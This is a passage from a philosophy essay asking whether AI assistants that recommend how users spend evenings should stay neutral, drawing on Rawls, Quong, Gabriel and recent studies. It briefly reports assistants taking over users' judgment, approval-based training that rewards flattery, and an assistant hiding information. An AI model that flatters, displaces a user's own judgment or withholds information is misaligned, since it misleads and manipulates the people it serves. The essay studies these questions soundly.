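*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that an assistant might be taking over a user's judgment. For instance, some assistants gave definitive moral verdicts on other people, and some wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common when people talked about relationships or lifestyle. Even a rate of one in two thousand would mean 5,000 cases a day on a service with ten million daily conversations.

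The study also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. A developer therefore can't show that its assistant respects users by pointing out that they like it. In Ruth's case the assistant was too critical, but these ratings give a company that trains its assistant on approval more reason to flatter her than to encourage her to go to a concert.

benmtappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, adds that we should compare a chatbot with whatever people would have used instead. If Ruth would otherwise have watched the first thing on her streaming service's home page, then the fair comparison is with a page that the service may have arranged to keep her watching. This helps in estimating how much harm an assistant does, though it wouldn't excuse the omission in (d). Someone who hides information from you can't defend himself by saying that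 another person would have hidden more.

### No tax and a way out

Tom pays nothing for the advice Ruth gets, and Ruth pays at most for a subscription she can cancel. This matters a great deal to the shared-grounds claim, which is about using everyone's money in everyone's name, but little to the poor-judge claim, which does not concern money.

A Catholic publisher could sell an assistant that suggested evening prayer before it suggested television. An atheist who found it irritating could buy another one, and the publisher would not be speaking for him. A market with many such assistants would fit Will Kymlicka's preference for judging ways of life in civil society. Neutralists therefore have no reason to demand neutrality from every provider. They may even welcome assistants with strong opinions, as long as buyers know what the opinions are.

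The freedom to leave is less useful to people who depend on an assistant. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a visually impaired man who turns down a public assistance programme because his AI assistant already helps him find his way around the city. If it starts lecturing him about television, he can't leave without losing that help. Gabriel and colleagues think developers may owe users who depend on them in this way something like the care that doctors and therapists owe their patients. This duty would seem to make unwanted lectures harder to justify, since patients don't expect their doctors to exploit their dependence.

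The terms of service are a poor substitute for consent, because many users never read them. Gabriel and colleagues add that people can't foresee every way they will use a general assistant. Ruth may have agreed to "personalised recommendations" without suspecting that the assistant would advise her on what kind of person to be.

### Whether companies owe public justification

Rawls's principle of legitimacy applies only to political power. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which considers whether AI systems could count as persons in Rawls's theory, quotes his remark that citizens exercise "final political and coercive power" over one another when they make laws. A company has no such power, since it can't fine a user for ignoring its advice, and the state can regulate it if it goes too far. On this view, an assistant doesn't have to justify its taste in series to all reasonable citizens, just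 as a bookshop doesn't.

The comparison with a bookshop is less convincing the larger the provider. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that private companies already exercise a kind of public power, and cites the social media platforms that moderate much of what people say to one another. It concludes that such power needs legitimacy, by which it means that the public in fact recognises it as justified authority. Rawls and Quong meant something different by the term. Most people might happily accept an assistant that treated a minority's way of life as a mistake, but their acceptance would not make it legitimate in Rawls's or Quong's sense.

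*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) extends neutrality to private developers but argues that they can't fully achieve it. Even if this is right, (a) and (c) still differ. The developer may be unable to make a list that favours no series, but it can choose whether to base the list on what Ruth enjoys or on what it thinks she ought to enjoy.

A large provider could also reduce the variety of pastimes, much as *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that a few dominant commercial platforms may restrict the development of diverse viewpoints. Suppose one assistant suggests evening plans to 80,000 of a city's 100,000 residents and slightly favours concerts over football. Each resident remains free to ignore it, but the football club may lose enough supporters to close, and the provider, unlike a city council, would not have to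 face the voters.

Personalised advice may solve only part of the problem. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), which studied AI agents that make choices on people's behalf, found that personalisation kept people's choices more distinct from one another but narrowed the range of what each person chose. A city whose assistants sent football fans to football might keep both its football club and its orchestra, but fewer of its residents might try the one they didn't already follow.

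A perfectionist can use this to argue for answer (b) without insulting Ruth. If Paul Billingham is right that the range of options in a society is a public good, an assistant that occasionally mentions something unfamiliar helps preserve that range for everyone, even if Ruth already chooses well. But the company would still be deciding which options deserve a mention, and nobody has authorized it to do that.

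*Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that the methods developers use to align models with human values contain a political philosophy, whether or not the developers notice. They have to choose, for example, between average opinion, expert judgment and the interests of the most vulnerable. Gabriel and colleagues would settle such choices through a fair process of public deliberation, which they hope will yield principles justifiable to people with different outlooks. This resembles the agreement on procedures that Chan discussed in 2000.

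A democratic procedure doesn't remove the danger that a majority of users will impose its tastes on the rest. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, warn that democratic control may lead to illegitimate coercion through AI. They suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and adding safeguards against monopoly. The safeguards seem especially important because football fans who lose every vote about the main assistant's values are much better off if they can switch to another.

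Some critics of powerful providers don't rely on public justification. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a commentary by the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, draws on the liberalism of fear, which puts protecting people from abuses of power before promoting good lives. He worries that personal advisers will turn injustices into private challenges. If Ruth stays at home because the last bus leaves at nine, for example, an assistant that encourages her to be more adventurous treats a fault in the bus service as a fault in her. Queloz wants advisers to prioritise preventing domination, follow norms that the public can contest, and recognise that some civic burdens can't be personalised.

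These demands are easier to apply to a company than Rawls's principle is. The company must let Ruth see what the assistant is designed to achieve, turn off advice she didn't ask for and switch to a competitor, but it doesn't need reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept for preferring one series to another. If Ruth lacks these options, the company has a power over how she spends her evenings that would be hard to justify even if its taste were excellent.

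### When the state supplies the assistant

Public bodies have begun to use AI assistants. In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) report that California made an assistant called Poppy generally available to state employees in September 2025, and that North Dakota's Legislative Council began using AI to help summarise bills the following month. They argue that the public deserves a say in the values of the systems its governments buy. An assistant that summarises bills will rarely have reason to recommend pursuits such as going to concerts, but it could easily describe a bill about churches or drugs in terms that favour one side.

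If the city gave every resident a free assistant, the whole neutralist objection would apply again, because Tom would pay for the assistant through his taxes and its recommendations would come from his own government. Answer (b) would be no worse than a poster listing concert times, but answer (c) would be considerably worse than a poster praising music. The city would be telling Ruth what was wrong with her evenings, and to do so it would need a record of them, which a custody court might one day request.

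The state could also act through private assistants. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) discusses AI "choice engines" that the law might authorise or require. He thinks they could help consumers who lack information or have biases that harm their future selves, while leaving them largely free to choose. If Ruth watches until two, for instance, she will be tired the next day. A law that required assistants to offer a warning mode to anyone who wanted one would help Martin and leave Ruth alone. A law that switched the mode on for everybody would not raise her taxes or remove any series, but it would make an assistant she pays for convey the state's doubts about her.
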